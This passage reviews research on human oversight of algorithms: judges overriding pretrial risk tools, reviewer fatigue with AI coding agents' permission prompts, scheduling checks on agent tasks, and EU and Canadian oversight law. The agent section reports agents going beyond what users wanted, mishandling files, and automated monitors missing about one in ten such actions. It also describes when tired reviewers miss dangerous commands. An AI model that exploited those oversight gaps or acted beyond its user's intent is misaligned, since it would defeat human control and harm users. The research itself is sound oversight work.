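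Angelova and colleagues studied a large mid-Atlantic city that built its own tool. The tool adds up points and gives the judge two coarse scores, each from 1 to 6. It recommends detention for everyone with the top score for risk of new crime, about 16% of cases, and release for the rest, with or without regular check-ins.

The city's judges also see things the tool ignores, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address, and any warning from a pretrial officer that the defendant may be a threat to a witness. They can override the tool for any reason, although the law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct. They do very little review in the sense used so far. They generally decide before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing usually lasts less than five minutes, and they typically ask the defendant nothing. They override 12% of the tool's recommendations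 to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In this city, 83% of defendants were released before trial, and 15.9% of them committed misconduct. The other 17% stayed in jail, so their records can't show whether the judges were right to detain them. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which the decisions under study determine which cases have a known outcome.

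Courts can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which makes it hard to evaluate both the judge and the algorithm. A defendant's later behaviour can show which of them was right when the judge releases someone the tool would have detained, but not when she detains someone the tool would have released. Angelova and colleagues calculate that, from the raw data alone, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0%, if every detained defendant would have committed misconduct, to 98%, if none would have.

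### Most judges in one city did worse than the tool

To narrow this range, Angelova and colleagues rely on how the court assigns cases. Judges rotate through shifts, so chance largely determines which judge a defendant gets, and different judges see similar defendants. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020.

To estimate the misconduct rate if the tool had made the decisions itself, the researchers look only at defendants it recommends releasing. Some judges release nearly all of these defendants and others release fewer. The researchers plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the defendants that judge released, then extend a line through the points to a release rate of 100%. There the line reaches 13.8%, the estimated misconduct rate if everyone in this group had been released. Repeating this for other cut-offs gives the estimated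 rates for stricter and more lenient versions of the tool.

They then compare each judge with the version of the tool that releases the same share of defendants. This separates skill from leniency. A judge who ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the tool, but releases more of them than it recommends, would have the same misconduct rate as the matching version.

By this comparison, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 90% of judges (standard error 6 points) did worse than the tool, and 69% (standard error 14 points) did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

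The comparison with chance is the less certain of the two. It relies on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everyone, compared with 15.9% of those it did release. If both figures were exact, the rate among the people the judges detained would be only about 9%. But the 14.7% could easily be off by two points in either direction, and at 16.7% the detained would be riskier than the released. Even at the lower overall rate of 14.7%, releasing everyone would increase the number of people who commit misconduct from about 132 to 147 per 1,000 defendants, while freeing 170 more people.

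The comparison with the tool is more robust. If the line is extended only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate, with worst-case assumptions beyond it, at least 87% of judges still do worse than the tool. Different aims don't seem to explain the result either. When Angelova and colleagues weight each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges do worse, and the share is at least 74% within every group they examine by race, age, education and severity of charge. The most likely remaining explanation is that judges make mistakes in weighing evidence.

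### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the tool. This was not just luck, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases help predict her results in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show who belongs to the 10%. To study what sets good judges apart, Angelova and colleagues use a looser "high-skill" group, which includes every judge with more than a one-in-ten chance of having outperformed the tool. The averages they report imply that this group handled a little over a fifth of the cases. Its misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the tool's, and the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above the tool's.

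High-skill judges overrode the tool about as often as other judges. Years of experience, gender, race, political party and having a law degree did not significantly predict whether a judge was high-skill, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be. Both groups gave similar weight to the information the tool uses.

High-skill judges and the other judges differed in how they used information the tool lacks. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the tool's inputs alone, then worked out how the judges would have done if they had always decided as the model predicted. High-skill judges did better than their predicted decisions, so they tended to have a good reason when they departed from their usual pattern. The other judges did worse than their predicted decisions.

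The other judges were, for example, less willing to release people who had no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither is a strong sign of risk. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors, which do predict misconduct. They also overreacted to hearings for people arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the four shifts after such a hearing, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. High-skill judges' release rates did not change significantly.

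High-skill judges also set different conditions for release. They ordered supervision 13 percentage points more often and drug or alcohol conditions 9 percentage points more often, while the other judges relied more on cash bail. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, part of the high-skill judges' advantage came from these conditions rather than from better choices about whom to release, and a tool that only ranks defendants could not have matched that part.

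### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues gave judges the tool's report in a randomly chosen half of cases. Their interim data cover 1,891 first arrests.

Random assignment gets around the selective labels problem when researchers compare judges with and without the report. Suppose each half contains 1,000 defendants, of whom 750 would behave well if released. If judges release 600 of these without the report and 580 with it, they set unnecessary cash bail for 150 people without it and 170 with it. In practice nobody knows how many would behave well, but the number is the same in both halves, so the difference is 20 whatever that number is.

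The report made judges agree with the tool more often, in 76% of cases instead of 70%, but did not significantly change how often they were wrong.

The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so for that comparison the researchers can only calculate a range. When the tool recommends cash bail and the judge releases the defendant, his behaviour shows who was right. When the tool recommends release and the judge sets cash bail, they allow for every possible outcome. Even so, they find that the tool alone would have set more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. When the outcome is violent crime, it would also have made more errors overall. (Llama 3, a language model from 2024 that they gave the same inputs, was also harsher and less accurate than the judges.)

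### Ranking defendants and drawing the line

Angelova and colleagues adjust the tool's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so their study tests how well the tool ranks defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues use the recommendations unchanged, so their study also tests where the formula sets its cut-off. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judges set it in 25%.

A risk tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still make more errors if its cutoff for recommending detention is in the wrong place. In this hypothetical example, 200 of 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct if released.

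| Who decides | Detained | Wrongly detained | Wrongly released | Errors | Errors if a wrongful release counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 250 | 170 | 120 | 290 | 410 |
| The tool, at its own cut-off | 360 | 240 | 80 | 320 | 400 |
| The tool, at the judge's detention rate | 250 | 155 | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The tool makes more errors than the judge at its own cut-off, as in Wisconsin, but fewer when the cut-off is set so that it detains the same share of defendants as she does, as in the mid-Atlantic city. If a wrongful release is twice as bad as a wrongful detention, the tool does better at either cut-off.

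The result of the real trial also depends on how the errors are weighted. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues can conclude that judges did better than the tool only if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, it must be at least 0.35 times as bad as the crime. Someone who thinks one violent crime is worse than three people needlessly facing cash bail would therefore find the trial inconclusive. The data did not favour the tool at any weight they tried.

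The result for violent crime mostly reflects leniency. About 5% of the arrestees were later arrested for a violent crime. If the share would have been the same with everyone released, a tool that ranked arrestees perfectly but recommended cash bail for 36% would be wrong about 31% of them. A judge who set cash bail for 25%, none of whom would have been arrested for a violent crime, would be wrong about 30%.

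Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the tools. The city developed its tool on its own defendants and updated it several times, and its scores predict misconduct nearly as well as a machine-learning model. The decisions also differ, because cash bail is not the same as detention, since some defendants pay it and go home. The Wisconsin results come from only about 40% of the cases in the trial, but they need weaker assumptions about unseen outcomes because they don't require extrapolating beyond the data.

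Neither study finds that judges using the tool do better than both judges alone and the tool alone. All the judges in the city had the tool, so the data can't show whether it helped them, only that most of them would have done better to follow its ranking. The trial could test this, and found no sign that the tool helped.

### When a recommendation becomes a default

Judges in both places rejected about half of the harsher recommendations, so they felt free to disagree. But a judge who releases a defendant against advice may face criticism if the defendant commits a crime. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a decision maker who treats the recommendation as a default and expects an extra penalty if she departs from it and is wrong.

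Suppose a judge assigns a loss of 1 to detaining someone who would have behaved well and 2 to releasing someone who commits misconduct. She should then release anyone whose probability of misconduct is below 1/(1 + 2), or one in three. If she also expects a further loss of 3, in blame, when someone she released against the tool's recommendation commits misconduct, her threshold for people the tool recommends detaining falls to 1/(1 + 2 + 3), or one in six.

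The tool recommends detaining a man who the judge knows has just moved in with his sister and started addiction treatment. Given both the recommendation and this knowledge, she puts his probability of misconduct at 0.25. The expected loss is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 if she releases him and 0.75 if she detains him, so she believes the recommendation is wrong. But with the blame included, her own expected loss from releasing him is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. She therefore detains him, and out of 100 such defendants she keeps 75 in jail needlessly.

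Without the tool, the judge would have released the defendant, because the recommendation can only have raised her estimate of his risk. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every possible rule for making recommendations does worse than making none. The classical result that information can't harm someone who reasons correctly doesn't apply, because the recommendation changes the consequences she faces for errors as well as what she knows.

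The selective labels problem also exposes judges to more blame for releasing defendants than for jailing them. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a judge who jails a low-risk defendant may face no scrutiny, because nobody sees how the defendant would have behaved if released. Advice to detain is therefore harder to reject than advice to release.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* provides some direct evidence that recommendations change judges' incentives. It uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright's explanation is that judges have less to fear from a mistake when the algorithm recommended the same decision. The mid-Atlantic city offers weaker evidence. Release rates there drop by nearly 14 percentage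 points where the recommendation switches from release to detention, but the score judges see also rises from 5 to 6 at that point, so they may be responding to the higher score.

Whether fear of blame makes decisions worse depends on how good the judge's overrides would have been without it. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a judge who doesn't fear blame uses her own knowledge correctly. Most judges in the city did not use theirs correctly, so a penalty for overriding might have made them more accurate, while discouraging the few whose overrides were good.

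### Recommending only where it helps

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if judges are too reluctant to reject advice to detain, the tool should save that advice for higher risks. They also propose a third message, "don't know", which a judge can't be blamed for ignoring. They prove that with this message available, some rule for making recommendations does at least as well as both the judge alone and the tool alone. A tool that always answered "don't know" would match the judge alone.

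Where judges see a score instead of a recommendation, the tool could withhold scores in the middle of the range. Those scores are the least useful for deciding what to do, yet a judge may still read one just above the cut-off as advice to detain. Withholding them works only if she treats a missing score as neutral, and she may not if she suspects that it was high. The "refer" label in the lending example also set the middle cases apart, but it was meant to make the officer review them, whereas withholding a score lets the judge use what she already knows.

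Using data from their trial, with new crime as the outcome, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that judges should see the tool's recommendation only when the scores for missing court and new crime are both fairly high and the violence flag is on. This rule would reduce errors by about one percentage point compared with never showing the recommendation.

Because some judges override the risk score more accurately than others, courts could also give those judges more freedom to do so. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy will suit every judge, but their estimates are too imprecise for a court to decide fairly whose overrides to restrict. They suggest training judges to focus on the most relevant information that the tool lacks, and giving them regular feedback about released defendants who committed misconduct. That feedback would not show judges which detained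 defendants they should have released.

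## AI agents that ask for approval: rationing a reviewer's attention

In the models of review so far, checking one claim never makes the next check worse. That seems unrealistic for people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with many steps by themselves. A coding agent edits files, installs software and runs commands on its user's computer, and it asks for permission before steps that might do damage. After enough requests, the user may stop reading them.

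The escalation rule is usually a boundary set in advance. OpenAI's agent Codex works in a sandbox that limits where it can write files and whether it can reach the network, and it must ask for approval before doing anything outside. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 crossed that boundary (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 2026). Developers using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with permission prompts face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, in which a second program rather than the user checks the agent's actions, the default on its individual and team plans.

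### A model of a reviewer who tires

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a guard, a program that gives each proposed action a risk score and either lets it run or sends it to a human reviewer. If the guard sends too few actions, dangerous ones run unreviewed, but if it sends too many, the reviewer tires and approves dangerous ones.

She catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

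where ℓ is the number of requests she has handled, including this one, and C is her capacity. With a capacity of 25, she catches every danger among the first 25 requests. The 45th request is 20 past her capacity, so she catches a danger there with probability 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. From the 65th request on, she catches one in five.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 20 are dangerous and arrive evenly spaced among the rest. The 25 actions that the guard scores as riskiest include 13 of the dangerous ones, the top 50 include 18, and the top 70 include 19.

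| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous actions the guard lets run | Dangerous actions she approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 70 | 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

With 50 requests, her chance of missing a dangerous action is zero for the first 25 and then climbs from 2% to 50%, for an average of 13%. Sending her the other 50 also lets her see the last two dangerous actions, but raises the average to 44%.

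The decision to request a review should therefore account for the harm to later reviews. Once the reviewer is past her capacity, each extra request lowers her chance of catching each later dangerous request by 0.02, until that chance reaches its floor. If ten dangerous requests are still to come before then, she will catch 0.2 fewer of them on average, so the extra request is worth sending only if it is more than 20% likely to be dangerous.

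Turan ran the model on 125 proposed actions, chosen mostly because they were hard to judge. A language model scored their risk, and Turan labeled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. With a capacity of 25, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the guard sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer. At that rate, 42% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when the guard sent everything. With a capacity of 50, sending 72% worked best, and 22% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the guard sent everything.

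Turan assumed a curve for how the reviewer tires, without measuring anyone's fatigue, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that curve. The curve also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes and never takes a break to recover. The labels are open to dispute too. When a language model labelled the same actions in the role of three different reviewers, it called 87 actions safe in one role and only 45 in another.

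### What real reviewers catch

Users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the company's August figures. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users have stopped looking, because if 98 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive person approves 98. The program that now reviews requests in Codex can't get tired, and it approves about 99% of them. Testing whether people are paying attention requires planting a dangerous request and seeing whether they approve it.

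Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These figures are the closest thing to a measurement of Turan's curve. They fall as the number of requests grows, as the model assumes, but even fresh testers did worse than Turan's reviewer does at her most tired. Suppose the reviewer in the example above catches 17% of dangers in her first 50 requests and 5% after that. She catches 2.2 of the 20 dangerous actions if the guard sends 25 requests, 3.1 if it sends 50 and 2.2 if it sends all 100. Sending 50 is still best, but it lets about 17 dangerous actions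 through.

The testers may have been unusually careless, because they were working in a test environment with no files of their own to lose. Each also saw only one dangerous command, and someone who saw them more often would presumably be more alert. Anthropic was also testing its own product. In its data from real use, the automated check again did better, but this evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check.

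Requiring approval from both a tester and the program would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the program alone. The gain is small because the testers rejected only six commands that the program allowed. A careful expert could add more. The program missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and Anthropic warned that it was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

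Reviewers with more time also miss many defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts at these tasks. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

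Reviewers caught the hidden defect 12 times in 24 when it came straight after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but only once in 11 when there was one correct task in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that seeing a failure makes reviewers more attentive only briefly.

Participants also got better as the session went on, which can't happen under Turan's curve. They caught 28% of hidden defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues showed them how their first three solutions had turned out. Six tasks may be too few to tire anyone, and feedback may also offset some of the fatigue. A user who approves a harmful command may not get feedback until much later.

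Reviewers approve a larger share of AI-written code as the months pass. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes that agents had proposed to public software projects. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes to the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved, attentive reviewers would also have approved more and found less to comment on.

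### Users who turn the requests off

People who get too many requests can also change the rule for when the agent asks. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point either started a session this way or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

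*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Turan's model doesn't account for either problem. A user who is asked too often may stop reviewing requests, and even a rested reviewer can't judge a request she doesn't understand.

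The companies have responded with selective automation. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because the user can inspect and undo such edits later. A program checks riskier actions, and the user takes over approvals if the program blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In the Codex snapshot, a program approved 713 of the 720 requests. The agent found a safer route for four of the other seven, so only three reached the user.

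Anyone can review three requests. But if the program wrongly approves an action, no person sees it before it runs. Trębacz and colleagues tested the program on invented cases of agents overstepping their instructions, and it missed about one in ten.

Organisations that keep human approval can spread the reviewing among more people. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends working in shifts and rotating between tasks, and treats it as a warning sign if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. Spreading the work takes more staff as the number of agents grows, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can do more than their reviewers can keep up with long before anything visibly fails.

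### Asking a person about part of a case

A system can also ration a reviewer's attention within a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divide a case into questions and send only some of them to a person. Their example is the review of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. An AI scores each paper on ten aspects, such as clarity and originality. A statistical model then combines these scores with human judgements on a few aspects to predict the average score the paper's reviewers gave it.

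In the simplest version of their rule, the value of asking a person about an aspect is

β² × Var(H).

H is the part of the human judgement that the AI's scores can't predict, Var(H) is its variance across papers, and β measures how strongly it affects the final score. The value of asking a person to judge an aspect is β² × Var(H). For an aspect with a β of 2 and a variance of 0.01, that is 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Another aspect with a β of 1 and a variance of 0.09 has a value of 0.09, so a person should judge that one first.

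Even a large gap between an AI's ratings and people's may not be a reason to ask a person, because some gaps can be corrected without asking. If an AI rates every paper's clarity 0.2 too high, for example, subtracting 0.2 recovers the human judgement. But no correction can recover people's originality ratings from an AI that gives almost every paper the same score. When Tan and colleagues picked the aspects on which they expected the AI and people to disagree most, predictions were clearly worse than with their own rule.

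They tested the rule on 3,408 papers. The table gives the results for one of their three AI models, GPT-5-mini.

| Information used | Average error, on a scale of 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| The AI's own overall score | 1.87 |
| The AI's scores on ten aspects | 0.70 |
| Human judgements on all ten aspects | 0.481 |
| The AI's scores, plus human judgements on three aspects | 0.475 |

The rule selected the same three aspects for every paper: originality, significance, and whether the evidence supports the claims. A fixed list of those three did as well as the rule, and a sensible editor might have chosen them without any mathematics.

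Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgements from existing reviews, so nobody in the study answered only three questions. The same reviewers had also given the scores being predicted, which is why Tan and colleagues consider their results probably optimistic. When they used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still captured 89% to 95% of the improvement available from all ten.

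It is less clear how much work this saves. A reviewer who has to judge only originality must still read the paper, which takes about as much effort for three questions as for ten. Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved.

The rule used by Tan and colleagues also never sent questions about ethics to a person. Fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned ethics, so judgements about it barely varied and the formula gave them almost no value. An escalation rule for agents could fail to flag a rare but disastrous kind of command for the same reason. Tan and colleagues recommend always sending such questions to a person, which adds one question per paper and hardly changes the average error.

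### Choosing when to check a long task

A reviewer who can't approve every step might check the work a few times instead. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, study when those checks should come. In their model, an agent works in stages without knowing exactly what the person wants. The expected error in each stage grows with the number of stages since the last check, and each check removes a fixed share of the error that has built up since the previous one. Later checks take more effort because the draft is longer. Luo and Ding prove that in the best schedule the gaps between checks never shrink.

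This example assumes ten stages and three checks. The error is 1 in the first stage after a check, 2 in the second, and so on, and each check removes 80% of it. Reading carries a penalty of 0.4 for each stage of the draft.

| Checks after stages | Remaining error | Cost of reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6 and 9 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 11.8 |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 11.0 |

Checking at equal gaps leaves less error than checking after stages 1, 4 and 9, but the person reads 18 stages of draft instead of 14. With these numbers, the second schedule is the best possible. If the penalty for reading were only 0.1 per stage, equal gaps would have the lower (better) score, 6.4 against 6.8.

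The result therefore depends on the reviewer rereading the whole draft at each check. A programmer who reads only what has changed since the last check reads nine stages under either schedule, so she would do better with equally spaced checks.

Luo and Ding tried several schedules on two tasks: writing literature reviews for 40 papers and building ten web pages. Language models served as the reviewers and also graded the results from 1 to 10.

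| Checks after stages | Literature review: quality | Literature review: text read (tokens) | Web page: quality | Web page: stages read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

Three checks helped regardless of when they happened. Leaving all three until late required much more reading and produced no better work than the best earlier schedules. Among the literature reviews, the differences in quality between schedules are too small to mean much. The simulated reviewers could not tire, so the experiments provide little evidence about how a tired person would perform.

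A study of failures gives another reason to check early. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI to trace where the error began in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In half of the runs, the error began in the first fifth of the run, and it usually surfaced much later. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, so an attentive reader might have found it. Because the study covers only failed runs, it can't show how often an early check would interrupt work that was going well.

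The earliest check comes before the agent acts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance and planned the work with the agent, as well as watching it and reviewing the result. Claude Code can present a plan for approval, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of that difference must arise because a plan contains more to disagree with. But people do seem to read the plans, and each plan is a single request that covers many later actions.

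## Laws that require a human reviewer, and who pays for errors

European Union law often requires banks and benefits offices to keep a person involved in algorithmic decisions, so they can't drop human review the way a developer tired of permission prompts can switch them off.

### In every decision, or only on request

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

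By default, a human must take part in every important decision, but under those two exceptions a human need only review a decision on request. The exceptions change the escalation rule, because claimants rather than caseworkers then choose which claims get a closer look.

The word "solely" seems to exempt decisions in which an employee signs whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that apparent exemption in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, which held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend.

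Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception so that a company could automate a decision even if a person could have made it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an analysis by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that the Council, which represents the member states, dropped this change in its first compromise draft. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), returned to the explanatory text on Article 22 in May. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October, and *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own in February. The original Article 22 applies until the two agree.

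Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article doesn't generally require them to check every output. But when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

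These duties don't bind anyone yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists human oversight among the obligations affected. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems, such as those for credit scoring or screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

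Canada's federal government set a simpler and stricter rule for its own agencies. The 2021 version, which Green (2022) describes in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, required a person to make the final decision whenever an agency used a high-risk system. Claimants didn't have to ask for a human, but the agency couldn't save its reviewers for the cases that needed them.

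### Rules that assume people can catch the errors

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to override the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them depend on people being able to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but most research suggests that people can't do this reliably.

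If so, the rules may do harm as well as fail to help. Suppose a benefits agency wants to use a tool that would wrongly refuse 100 eligible claimants a month. Nobody would let it run by itself, but if a caseworker signs each refusal, the agency can present the tool as mere advice and start using it. If she catches 15 of the 100 mistakes, 85 people lose money under an arrangement that was supposed to protect them, and the agency and the vendor can blame her. Green calls the result "a false sense of security".

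Green proposes that governments scrutinize algorithms earlier, before adopting them, rather than ban them or let them decide alone. An agency that wanted to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the task and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed this justification and a democratic process had approved it. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted would fail at this stage, whoever was going to supervise it.

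The evidence for the two parts of Green's argument differs in strength. Experiments can test the claim that people can't catch a tool's errors, and the results since 2022 are mixed. Most of the bail judges described earlier made worse decisions when they overrode the tool, but radiologists in the Swedish trial rejected hundreds of AI flags and still found more cancers than the usual pairs of readers. The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is harder to test, because it depends on what governments would have done without the rules. It is supported by cases where an agency would have dropped the tool, and undermined by cases where the agency would have run it with no caseworker at all. A survey of policies can't show which is more common.

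Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers make a mistake in how they think about combining people with machines. Lawmakers add a flexible but inconsistent person to a consistent but inflexible algorithm, hoping to get the best of both. *Humans in the Loop* calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combination creates new problems. For example, reviewers may lose skills they no longer practise, or have to take over in a crisis without knowing what led up to it.

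Crootof and colleagues also point out that laws rarely specify what the human reviewer is there to do. They distinguish nine possible roles, which include correcting errors, giving reasons, treating people with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. These roles can require quite different working conditions. A caseworker who is there to correct errors needs time, access to the file and a score she knows how to read. If she is there to treat claimants with dignity, she needs to meet them, and her accuracy matters less. If she is there to take responsibility, she needs the power to refuse to use the tool. An office that hires one person and gives her two minutes per claim meets none of these conditions. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to choose the role first, and then regulate the whole arrangement of person, software and workload.

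### What a person can offer besides accuracy

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this and still want a person involved, partly for accountability. That argument works better for the manager who chose the tool and set the workload than for the official who reviews its recommendations. A wronged claimant can demand an explanation from the official, and a court can question her, but her answers are worth little if she approved 300 recommendations that day. Green also worries that agencies will blame staff who had no real control.

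Another reason is that people should be able to contest decisions about themselves. A claimant may know that the office has confused her with someone of the same name. The office then needs someone who will listen and has the authority to change the result, even if that person is no more accurate than the algorithm on the average claim. This reason supports review on request more than review of every case.

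The strongest reply is that human review can improve accuracy, because people sometimes know things the algorithm doesn't. Green accepts that rigid rules can't respond to unusual circumstances and that fairness to an individual sometimes requires human judgement. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found field evidence for this among child-protection workers whose screening tool sometimes showed the wrong risk score because of a software fault. The workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) cites this work as a case in which people showed no significant tendency either to avoid the algorithm or to defer to it too much.

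A rule that requires a human reviewer for every decision can be justified where the reviewer has information the algorithm lacks and uses it well. That has to be shown for each kind of decision, which is roughly what Green's written justification would require.

### More people use the algorithm, and use it worse

Oversight may also make people more willing to use algorithms. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) ran an online experiment in which 292 participants chose between predictions from an algorithm and predictions from another, equally accurate participant. They picked the algorithm about two thirds of the time, and that share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust its recommendations.

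Participants' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Participants were also least likely to intervene when a recommendation was far from the truth, which is when a correction would have helped most. A law that relies on people to catch an algorithm's worst errors depends on them being more likely to intervene when the error is large.

The experiment used a simple prediction task that affected no one else, and the participants weren't professionals. The human alternative was as accurate as the algorithm, so choosing the algorithm more often didn't improve accuracy and couldn't offset the harm from the adjustments. Outside the laboratory, wider use of an algorithm could improve accuracy. Suppose an algorithm is right in 90% of cases and offices that don't use it are right in 80%. If staff can't override it, 60 of 100 offices adopt it, and average accuracy is 86%. If staff can override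 it, 67 adopt it.

| Accuracy in offices whose staff can override the algorithm | Average accuracy across all 100 offices |
|---|---|
| 90% (overrides do no harm) | 86.7% |
| 89% | 86.0% |
| 87% | 84.7% |

The right to override is worth granting here only if it lowers accuracy by less than about one point, which is a tenth of the algorithm's advantage over the offices. If that advantage were bigger, a lawmaker could accept a larger loss of accuracy from overrides. A government that can order its agencies to use the algorithm doesn't need to win them over, so granting the right would lower accuracy without gaining anything in return.

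If the algorithm in this example were right only 75% of the time, each of the seven extra offices would lose five percentage points of accuracy by adopting it. This illustrates Green's complaint that the promise of human control raises uptake whether or not the tool is good enough to use.

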